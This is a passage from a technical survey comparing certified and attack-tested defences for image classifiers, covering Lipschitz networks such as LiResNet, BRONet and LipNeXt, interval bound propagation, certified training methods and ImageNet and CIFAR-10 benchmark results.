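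A tighter bound would not give an ordinary network a large certified radius, because the margin itself falls steeply. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. It starts at 10.2 and reaches zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

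Orthogonal layers solve the problem of multiplying constants. An orthogonal matrix W rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so ‖Wx‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ for every x. Each layer's constant is therefore 1, and the product stays at 1 however many layers the network has. The activation functions between the layers can still shorten vectors. ReLU, the most common one, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns (3, −4), which has length 5, into (3, 0), which has length 3. Lipschitz networks often use MinMax instead, which sorts the values in pairs and preserves the vector's length.

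Even then, the certificate is usually smaller than the true distance, because the margin may shrink more slowly than the bound allows. Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks designed so that the score's gradient has length 1 all the way to the decision boundary. For these networks, the certificate equals the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, as in the linear example.

A small Lipschitz constant L gives a useful certificate only when the margin is large, so the training loss has to reward large margins. One common method subtracts √2 · L · ε from the correct class's logit before computing cross-entropy. The loss then stays high until the margin exceeds what a certificate at radius ε requires.

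### LiResNet and BRONet

Hu and colleagues produced the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet with a network called LiResNet. They had to change the residual block, the basic unit of a ResNet, which adds a small network g to its own input:

r(x) = x + g(x).

If g has a Lipschitz constant of K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. The block reaches that bound only when the change in g(x) points in the same direction as the change in x, which is unlikely when x has thousands of values. If K is 1 and the two changes are at right angles, the block stretches the change in x by a factor of √2 instead of 2. Over 12 such blocks, the total factor is 64 instead of 4,096.

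LiResNet uses a single convolution for g and places the activation after the block, which makes the block linear. Software can then estimate the Lipschitz constant of x + g(x) directly. As a result, adding blocks raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.5% with six blocks to 66.6% with 18, while conventional ResNets stayed at about 60%.

Hu and colleagues also changed the loss, because pushing back only the boundary with the leading wrong class worked badly when there were many classes. During the first 100 passes over TinyImageNet, more than 30% of images had a different leading wrong class from the pass before, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues had seen the same switching when they trained with the CW loss. The new loss, EMMA, raises every wrong class's logit by the amount it could gain within the radius, so training pushes back all the boundaries. EMMA increased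 certified accuracy by 1.5 points on TinyImageNet and 0.1 points on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, LiResNet had 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. However, the radius is very small for images of this size. It covers L-infinity changes of only up to about a tenth of one brightness step.

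BRONet, from Lai and colleagues, replaces LiResNet's estimated constants with exactly orthogonal layers. Each layer starts from an unconstrained matrix V and computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. This reverses the part of the input that lies in the directions spanned by V and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W turns (3, 4) into (−4, −3), and the length stays at 5. For convolutions, the method applies the same formula at each frequency after a Fourier transform. Some earlier orthogonal layers relied on truncated series or repeated approximation, which could leave the constant slightly above 1.

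Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to widen every margin, especially on a large dataset. Their logit annealing loss is

−T · (1 − p)^β · ln p,

where p is the correct class's probability after the offset described above, T is a temperature and β is a positive setting. As p approaches 1, the factor (1 − p)^β approaches zero, so images with comfortable margins stop influencing the training.

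On ImageNet, BRONet reached 37.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, compared with 35.3% for Lai and colleagues' own LiResNet baseline. The new loss accounted for 1.3 points of the gain, while a different pooling layer and the orthogonal layers that give the network its name added 0.5 points each. Adding two million generated images to the training set raised certified accuracy to 40.7% at the same radius. With those images, it was 30.3% at 72/255 and 21.6% at 108/255.

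### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, extended the approach to networks with one and two billion parameters. Previous methods rebuilt their orthogonal matrices from other parameters, or estimated constants, throughout training. LipNeXt stores each orthogonal matrix X and updates it by multiplication:

X ← X · exp(A).

The matrix A comes from the gradient and satisfies Aᵀ = −A, which guarantees that exp(A) is orthogonal. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so X stays orthogonal in exact arithmetic. Large networks train with small steps, so A is small and a few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are enough to approximate exp(A). The omitted terms cause slight errors, which the program removes after each pass over the data by resetting X to the nearest orthogonal matrix.

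LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a convolution on one channel, with the image's edges wrapping around, preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel and may reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position up, down, left or right, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels before and after. The activation takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 53.6% with no channels shifted, 73.2% with a quarter shifted and 67.4% with all shifted. Shifting every channel may erase information about where things are in the image.

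The table gives ImageNet results, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Parameters | Certified at L2 radius 36/255 | Certified at L2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | 35.0% (45.6%) | 14.2% (18.8%) |
| BRONet | 86 million | 37.6% (49.3%) | – |
| BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 40.7% (52.3%) | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.3% (55.9%) | 21.1% (40.2%) |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.2% (57.0%) | 22.4% (41.0%) |

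LiResNet's figures for radius 1 come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, who list it as having 51 million parameters. They trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so no single network achieves both results in a row of the table. A user who wants the 22.4% at radius 1 gives up 16 points of clean accuracy.

LipNeXt's advantage depends on the radius. At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt network certified 8.2 points more than LiResNet and had more than twice its clean accuracy. At radius 36/255, it led BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point, despite having 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, and they might help it too.

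The scaling study used 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, which makes the task easier, so its trends are more informative than its absolute accuracies. The one-billion-parameter design reached 30.0% certified accuracy at radius 1 with 400 classes, against 21.1% with all 1,000. At a depth of 32 blocks, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2%, and doubling it again raised it to 30.0%. Each doubling roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Extra depth stopped helping sooner, with 26.2% at 32 blocks, 26.9% at 64 and 26.8% at 128. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson describe the gains as non-saturating, which fits the results for width better than those for depth.

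On eight H100 processors, one pass over ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, so it cannot use the fast low-precision arithmetic that LipNeXt uses.

### Where Lipschitz certificates run into trouble

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but programs round numbers and sometimes stop calculations early. Brau and colleagues point out that the power method, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large. If the estimate for each of 12 layers is 1% too low, the radius comes out about 13% too large. Brau and colleagues also cite a study that formally checked the certifier LiResNet builds on and found exploitable errors in its code. They warn that LipNeXt's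 certificates depend on the low-precision arithmetic used throughout its training.

Attention, the central operation of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. Certificates that need a finite Lipschitz constant therefore can't be used with standard versions of the Swin-L and ViT networks that do well in adversarial training. Hu and colleagues tried Lipschitz replacements for attention, and none matched LiResNet.

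Image size by itself is less of an obstacle. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certified a network that labels every pixel of a 1,024 by 1,024 street scene. Their method took about 0.1 seconds per image and certified 81.8% of pixels at an L2 radius of 0.1. Randomised smoothing certified 83.1% but took 62 seconds. On smaller photographs of pets, the gap between the certificates and the attack results widened as the radius grew, partly because the certificate allows for every output change of a given length, including changes that no allowed image could cause.

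Zhang and colleagues avoid rebuilding the network by certifying that a detector will reject adversarial images. An adversarial image within ε of a correctly classified one is also within ε of the decision boundary, so its margin is at most √2 · L · ε. Rejecting every image with a margin this small catches all such attacks. For pretrained networks, where no useful L is available, the detector estimates one near each image, and the guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. On a CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every adversarial image tested, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of them. However, at a radius of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images, or 32.2% after the network had undergone adversarial training.

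### Passing a box through a network

The images within L-infinity distance ε of an image x form a box, which interval bound propagation passes through the network. For a linear layer with weights W, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the new box's centre as W · x and its half-width as |W| · ε, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Any bias shifts the centre. ReLU then acts on both ends of each range.

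Take an image with two pixel values, 0.5 and 0.4, and a radius of 0.1. The ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.5. Suppose the first layer computes their sum and their difference:

- The sum lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and ReLU leaves it unchanged.
- The difference lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and ReLU changes this to 0 to 0.3.

If these two outputs are the logits of the correct and the wrong class, the margin is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the prediction is safe. This bound is lower than the true minimum of 0.6 because the sum is lowest when the first pixel is dark, while the difference is highest when that pixel is bright, and no image satisfies both conditions.

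Convex relaxations preserve some of these connections. A linear relaxation replaces ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. Over the range from −0.1 to 0.3, ReLU(d) is never above 0.75d + 0.075. Substituting this line keeps the margin as a function of the two pixels, and its minimum is 0.55. The table also shows the largest radius at which each method can certify this image.

| Method | Lowest margin at radius 0.1 | Largest certified radius |
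|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Exact answer | 0.60 | 0.40 |

*Position* (2025) makes the same comparison in general terms: interval bounds apply to more networks, and convex relaxations usually give tighter results.

An exact answer requires splitting the problem into cases. In the example, a verifier can treat positive and negative differences separately, and the network is linear in each case. With k units whose sign is undecided, there can be 2ᵏ cases, so 30 such units could produce more than a billion.

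Interval bounds also loosen with depth. Suppose each layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs, both divided by √2. This layer is orthogonal, so it is ideal for an L2 certificate, and applying it twice returns the original values. But the interval calculation multiplies the width of the box by √2 at each layer, so after 20 layers the box is 1,024 times too wide, even without any ReLU. The bounds loosen faster in wide layers. If a unit combines 100 inputs with weights of ±0.1, its interval is ten times as wide as that of each input.

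### Training for interval bounds

Training can keep the boxes small. The basic method computes the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest for each wrong class, then minimises the cross-entropy on these worst-case logits. Networks trained this way are easier to certify but lose a lot of clean accuracy.

Replacing the boxes with tighter relaxations during training gives worse results. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work that attributes this to the tighter relaxations making the loss discontinuous and hard to optimise. Recent methods instead combine interval bounds with PGD attacks. The combined loss is no longer a true upper bound, but the certificates remain valid because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

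The table gives results on TinyImageNet at an L-infinity radius of 1/255, all from Melis and colleagues' comparison.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 26.8% | 19.8% |
| SABR: a smaller box around an attacked image | 30.6% | 21.0% |
| MTL-IBP: weighted sum of PGD and interval losses | 36.0% | 27.7% |
| CC-DIST: also imitates a robust network's features | 43.8% | 27.9% |
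| AD-CERT: imitates a robust network's probabilities | 40.1% | 28.2% |

AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues' own method, leads CC-DIST by only 0.3 points and has lower clean accuracy. Most of the progress came earlier, from giving the interval loss less weight. Melis and colleagues tried weights between 0.0005 and 0.05. As they lowered the weight, clean accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

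### Why these results stop at small images

TinyImageNet at 1/255 is the hardest dataset in this 2026 comparison, and the network has only seven layers. A standard ImageNet picture has about 12 times as many pixel values, and networks that classify such pictures well are much deeper and wider. The main obstacle to certifying these larger networks is that the interval boxes grow with every layer, and training that limits this growth leaves the network less able to tell classes apart. The interval calculation itself takes little more computation than two passes through the network.

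Exact verification is limited instead by its running time, which can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units. Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines linear relaxations with case splitting. It works on their interval-trained networks because that training leaves few units undecided. When they ran it on adversarially trained networks of the same seven-layer design, it certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

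## Attack-tested and certified defences compared at the same radius

On ImageNet, most attack results are for L-infinity changes, but most certificates are for L2 changes. A fair comparison therefore needs networks adversarially trained in the L2 norm.

### ImageNet networks trained for L2 robustness

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) covers four residual networks, each trained at nine L2 radii from 0.01 to 5. Training started from random weights and ran for 90 passes over ImageNet. The attack was three-step PGD with a step size of two thirds of the radius. The table gives clean accuracy for three of the networks.

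| Network | Undefended | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 65.5% | 62.3% | 53.1% | 45.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 62.8% | 56.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50-4 | 77.9% | 76.5% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 65.2% |

Larger networks lose less clean accuracy. Training at radius 3 lowers it by about 17 points for ResNet-18, 13 for ResNet-50 and 8 for Wide ResNet-50-4. The drop for ResNet-50 is about the same as with L-infinity training at 4/255, which leaves it with 63.9% clean accuracy.

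Attack results come from two other sources. MadryLab's 2019 software library, *robustness*, includes a ResNet-50 trained at L2 radius 3. It has 57.9% clean accuracy and 35.1% accuracy under 100-step PGD at that radius. An undefended ResNet-50 has 3.0% accuracy at radius 0.5. MadryLab used ordinary training settings and expected tuning to add a few points. The 2020 ResNet-50 has five points more clean accuracy at the same training radius, so the 35.1% may not apply to it.

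Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the accuracy of the library's L2-trained ImageNet network by less than 0.1 points, but a different attack might find more errors. The library's CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, trained at L2 radius 0.5, has 70.1% accuracy under PGD at that radius. Gowal and colleagues list what is probably the same network, with the same clean accuracy and 69.2% under AutoAttack. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack is about one point there, but it was about four for the L-infinity ResNet-101 that Reznik and colleagues list.

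*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) reports attack results for the 2020 networks but doesn't describe the attack. Most of its figures for training radii 1 and 3 look too high. Its ResNet-50 trained at radius 3 loses only 3.4 points under attack. MadryLab's loses 22.8 points when attacked at radius 3 and 3.5 at radius 0.5, which suggests that the paper's test used a radius of about 0.5. Wide ResNet-50-4 loses 24.5 points, which is plausible for radius 3, so only its results are worth using.

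### Results at L2 radii from 0.5 to 3

The table compares these networks with the certified ones, with clean accuracy in brackets. It includes DRT, a smoothing method from 2021 that has the highest certified accuracy at radii 2 and 3 in Carlini and colleagues' comparison. For smoothing methods, the last column gives the number of noisy copies used for each certificate. A dash marks a missing value.

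| Defence | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Attack or proof | Parameters | Extra data | Test images | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained at radius 3 | 54.4% (57.9%) | 50.7% (57.9%) | 43.0% (57.9%) | 35.1% (57.9%) | 100-step PGD | 26 million | no | – | 1 |
| Wide ResNet-50-4, one network per radius | 69.0% (76.5%) | 62.8% (75.5%) | – | 45.2% (69.7%) | attack of unknown type | 223 million | no | – | 1 |
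| SmoothAdv, ResNet-50 | 56% (65%) | 43% (54%) | 27% (40%) | 20% (40%) | smoothing proof | 26 million | no | 500 | 100,000 |
| DRT | 46.8% (52.2%) | 44.4% (55.2%) | 30.4% (49.8%) | 23.4% (49.8%) | smoothing proof | – | no | – | – |
| Diffusion denoising | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) | smoothing proof | 857 million | yes | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| LipNeXt | – | 22.4% (41.0%) | – | – | Lipschitz proof | 2 billion | no | – | 1 |

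The first two rows give upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the other four give lower bounds. A comparison between the two kinds is therefore conclusive only where the certified figure is higher than the attack figure. This happens at radius 0.5, where diffusion denoising has a certified accuracy of 71.1% and Wide ResNet-50-4 keeps 69.0% under attack. But with 1,000 test images, the certified figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the two-point lead could be due to chance.

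From radius 1 upwards, the best accuracy under attack is higher than the best certified accuracy, by 8.5 points at radius 1, 12.6 at radius 2 and 21.8 at radius 3. A better attack or a tighter proof could shrink these leads. To lower Wide ResNet-50-4's score to DRT's at radius 3, a new attack would have to break almost half of the images the model still classifies correctly. That seems unlikely, given that AutoAttack usually lowers PGD scores by a few points. The lead at radius 1 is less secure, especially as the attack used is unknown.

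A network's certified accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, since no proof can certify an image that the network already gets wrong. Even a perfect proof could therefore certify at most 41.0% for LipNeXt at radius 1, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 keeps 50.7% under attack at that radius with about one eightieth of the parameters. At radius 2, SmoothAdv's clean accuracy of 40% is also below the 43.0% that the ResNet-50 keeps under attack. Unless PGD missed many errors, these two certified networks are less robust than the ResNet-50, as well as hard to prove robust. Diffusion denoising has a clean accuracy of 77.1% at radius 1, so a loose proof could account for its whole gap to the ResNet-50.

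The base models differ too. The classifier behind diffusion denoising has 88.6% accuracy before any noise, while the undefended Wide ResNet-50-4 has 77.9%. SmoothAdv and MadryLab's network are the closest match, because both use a ResNet-50 and no extra data. SmoothAdv's certified accuracy is 1.6 points above the MadryLab network's accuracy under attack at radius 0.5, but 7.7 points below it at radius 1 and 15 to 16 points below it at radii 2 and 3. The MadryLab network uses one set of weights at all four radii, whereas SmoothAdv needs different networks for different radii. Carlini and colleagues point out that diffusion denoising needs only a different noise level, without retraining.

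The adversarially trained networks in the table use training methods from 2019 and 2020, and newer methods would probably do better. Singh and colleagues' small vision transformer had 50.4% accuracy at L2 radius 2, seven points more than the ResNet-50, although it was trained only on L-infinity adversarial examples.

The table gives no figure for LipNeXt at radius 0.5, but it would be at least 22.4%, since a certificate for radius 1 also covers every smaller change. It might be much higher for a network trained for radius 0.5. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius, so they trained the network in the table for changes of up to 1.5.

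Results on part of ImageNet don't belong in the table, because fewer classes make the task easier. Klabunde and colleagues also trained networks on 100 classes. Their ResNet-50 trained at radius 3 had 47.5% accuracy under attack, and a DenseNet-161 had 54.2%. MadryLab's ResNet-50, trained on all 1,000 classes, had 35.1% at the same radius.

### Comparisons on the same small network

Other experiments hold the network, the data and the radius fixed, but they use small networks and small images. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared adversarial training with four kinds of certified training. They tested every network with AutoAttack and ignored the certificates, so the differences they found can't be due to loose proofs.

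On TinyImageNet, the best certified method had an error rate up to 35 points higher than adversarial training on unaltered images and up to 20 points higher under attack. On CIFAR-10, the gaps were up to 25 and 15 points. On MNIST, they were 2 points on unaltered images and 6 under L2 attack, but certified training did better than adversarial training against L-infinity attacks.

The gaps were larger for L2 than for L-infinity. Of the four certified methods, COAP uses the tightest relaxation. It did best for L2 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for L-infinity on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. The usual finding that loose interval bounds train better networks than tight relaxations therefore does not hold for L2 changes or for small L-infinity radii.

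De Bartolomeis and colleagues identify three factors that widen the gap between COAP and adversarial training:

- **The radius.** The gap grew steadily with the L2 radius on CIFAR-10 and on artificial data. COAP's relaxation is tight for small changes and loosens as they grow.
- **The distance between classes.** Nobody can adjust this distance in a set of photographs, so the experiment used two classes of points on concentric spheres. Moving the spheres closer together raised the gap to 30 points on unaltered data and 35 under attack.
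- **The directions open to the attacker.** The experiment let the attacker move only along a few random directions at right angles to each other, then added more directions without changing the radius. The gap reached 25 points on unaltered data and 45 under attack for the spheres, and 15 and 5 points for CIFAR-10.

More directions matter because one is more likely to point towards the other class. The spheres were in ten dimensions, where a single random direction can be almost at right angles to the shortest path. With all ten directions available, the cosine of the angle between the path and the best direction is at least 1/√10, or about 0.32. An ordinary L2 limit allows every direction, including that of the shortest path.

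The proposed explanation is that all three factors increase the number of "unstable" neurons, whose input can be either positive or negative within the radius. A convex relaxation of ReLU is loose for these neurons and exact for the others. In the earlier two-pixel example, the difference between the pixels is 0.1 and can change by twice the radius, so its sign becomes uncertain once the radius exceeds 0.05. Training can tighten the bounds by keeping each neuron's input on one side of zero, but a network whose neuron inputs never change sign within the radius is linear there, which restricts what it can learn.

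This suggests that ImageNet would be hard for such methods, since many of its classes are close together and the test radii go up to 3. De Bartolomeis and colleagues left ImageNet out because certified training with convex relaxations doesn't scale to it.

Certified training can also make a network more robust to attacks. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, added interval bounds to single-step adversarial training, which is prone to catastrophic overfitting. One of their methods, Exp-IBP, multiplies the two losses:

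loss = (attack loss)^(1−α) · (interval loss)^α,

where α runs from 0 for pure adversarial training to 1 for pure interval training. Suppose the attack loss is 1 and the interval loss is 100. With α = 0.1, the product is about 1.6, while a weighted sum with the same α would be 10.9 and would consist mostly of the interval loss.

With α tuned for robustness under attack, Exp-IBP prevented the collapse in the usual tests of single-step training, and in some of them it matched or beat five-step PGD training. It did relatively better with shallower networks and longer training. Under those conditions, interval training alone beat ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 at large radii. De Palma and colleagues also propose ForwAbs, a penalty that imitates the interval loss but needs only one extra network evaluation, and it also prevented the collapse.

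On CIFAR-10, networks trained with more attack steps had lower interval losses, even though they were not trained with interval bounds. De Palma and colleagues suggest that multi-step training makes the network more nearly linear around each image, which tightens the bounds. A network can therefore be both easy to certify and robust under attack. The larger gaps in the 2023 comparison may be partly due to how heavily those methods weighted the bounds.

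### Loose proofs and less robust networks

A certified network can score below an adversarially trained one because its proof is loose or because it is less robust. Attacking the certified network separates the two causes:

total gap = (attack accuracy of the adversarially trained network − attack accuracy of the certified network) + (attack accuracy of the certified network − its certified accuracy).

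The first bracket measures the difference in robustness, and the second is the share of images that withstood the attack but could not be certified. Melis and colleagues report all the necessary figures for AD-CERT, which trains a certified student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher with the same seven-layer design. The last two columns of the table give the brackets in points, calculated from the AutoAttack and certified accuracies they report. All radii are L-infinity.

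| Dataset and radius | Teacher under attack | Student under attack | Student certified | Less robust network | Unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% | −0.81 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 4.02 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 5.30 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.02 | 2.95 |

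On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, almost the whole gap arises because the student is less robust than the teacher, so a perfect proof would raise the student's certified accuracy by less than a percentage point. On TinyImageNet, more than half of the gap is accuracy that the student keeps under attack but that has not been proved. On MNIST at 0.3, the student's certified accuracy is higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack, so the student is more robust on these test images.

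The loss of robustness under attack is much smaller here than in the 2023 comparison. On TinyImageNet at the same radius, the difference is 2 points, compared with up to 20 in 2023, although the networks differ. Most of the remaining loss is in clean accuracy, where the student trails its teacher by 6.7 points on TinyImageNet, 9.5 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 19.9 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The split depends on the strength of the attack. If AutoAttack misses errors on the student, those images count as unproved, in the second bracket, even though the network is less robust on them. A stronger attack would move them to the first bracket.

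The more robust of two networks can have the lower certified score. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST, the rival method that imitates a robust network's features, using the same teacher, training library and verifier as AD-CERT.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
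| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.0% | 70.0% | 59.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.4% | 30.7% | 27.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-DIST | 43.8% | 32.7% | 23.6% |

CC-DIST's accuracy under attack is about two points higher than AD-CERT's on both datasets, but its certified accuracy is four to five points lower. The comparison may be unfair to CC-DIST because CC-DIST used settings tuned for AD-CERT on CIFAR-10, and Melis and colleagues concede that further tuning could narrow the difference.

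Lowering the weight on the interval loss has a similar effect. On TinyImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack kept rising as the weight fell, even after certified accuracy had peaked and begun to decline.

Lipschitz certificates for L2 changes leave more accuracy unproved. Lai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 62.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, but its certified accuracy was 40.4%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Gowal and colleagues list kept 69.2% at the larger radius of 0.5. The gap between its accuracy under attack and the certified accuracy of Lai's network is therefore at least 29 points at 108/255. About 22 of these points are unproved and at least 7 reflect a less robust network, though the two architectures differ. The unproved part is probably larger than in Melis and colleagues' experiments because a Lipschitz certificate takes one pass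 and assumes the steepest possible fall in the margin, while the verifier in those experiments can search for the true minimum for up to 1,000 seconds.

### Attacks on certified ImageNet networks

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on ImageNet with the CW attack. One of their networks kept more than 60% accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.5, while the best PixelDP certificate at that radius covers 16% of images. Measured accuracy exceeds certified accuracy by at least 44 percentage points because the theorem is loose, and perhaps also because the attack was weak.

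A thorough attack on a smoothed classifier may take more computation than certifying its prediction. Salman and colleagues' attack on SmoothAdv kept improving up to about 128 noise patterns per step on CIFAR-10. If an ImageNet attack needed as many, 100 steps would take 12,800 forward and backward passes per image, while diffusion denoising certifies an ImageNet image with 10,000 forward passes.

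Lipschitz networks are much easier to attack, since they use no noise and have exact gradients. Running AutoAttack on LipNeXt at radius 1 would narrow the range for its robust accuracy, which is currently 22.4% to 41.0%. A minimum-norm attack would be even more informative, because one run gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at every radius and a distance to compare with each image's certified radius. DDN may be a better choice than CW, which did poorly on the certified CIFAR-10 network in Cinà and colleagues' benchmark.

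### The case for each kind of defence

No later attack can overturn a certificate, provided that the proof and the software are correct. Results from attack testing have held up less well. Athalye and colleagues broke or weakened seven of the nine defences they examined. A certificate also applies to a single image. Even if the true class of a new photograph is unknown, a certificate can guarantee that no change within the radius would alter the network's answer, though the answer may still be wrong. Accuracy under attack is an average over test images, so it gives no such guarantee for a new image.

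De Palma and colleagues consider robustness to strong attacks enough for many practical uses, but doubt that it suits safety-critical ones. Adversarial training remains effective at larger radii and needs only one pass per image. Its best ImageNet accuracy under attack at L2 radius 3 is 45.2%, almost twice the best certified accuracy. Adversarially trained networks also keep more of their clean accuracy at that radius, with 69.7% for Wide ResNet-50-4, compared with 60.0% for diffusion denoising and 49.8% for DRT.

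The difference in computation is greatest for smoothing. Carlini and colleagues give a latency of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32 on an A100, a data-centre processor. This figure probably refers to a whole batch, in which case the 10,000 copies needed for one certificate would take about eight minutes, close to the nine minutes that DiffSmooth took. If it does refer to a single image, they would take more than four hours. LipNeXt certifies an image in a single pass, but its clean accuracy is 41.0%, compared with 75.5% for the Wide ResNet-50-4 trained at radius 1.
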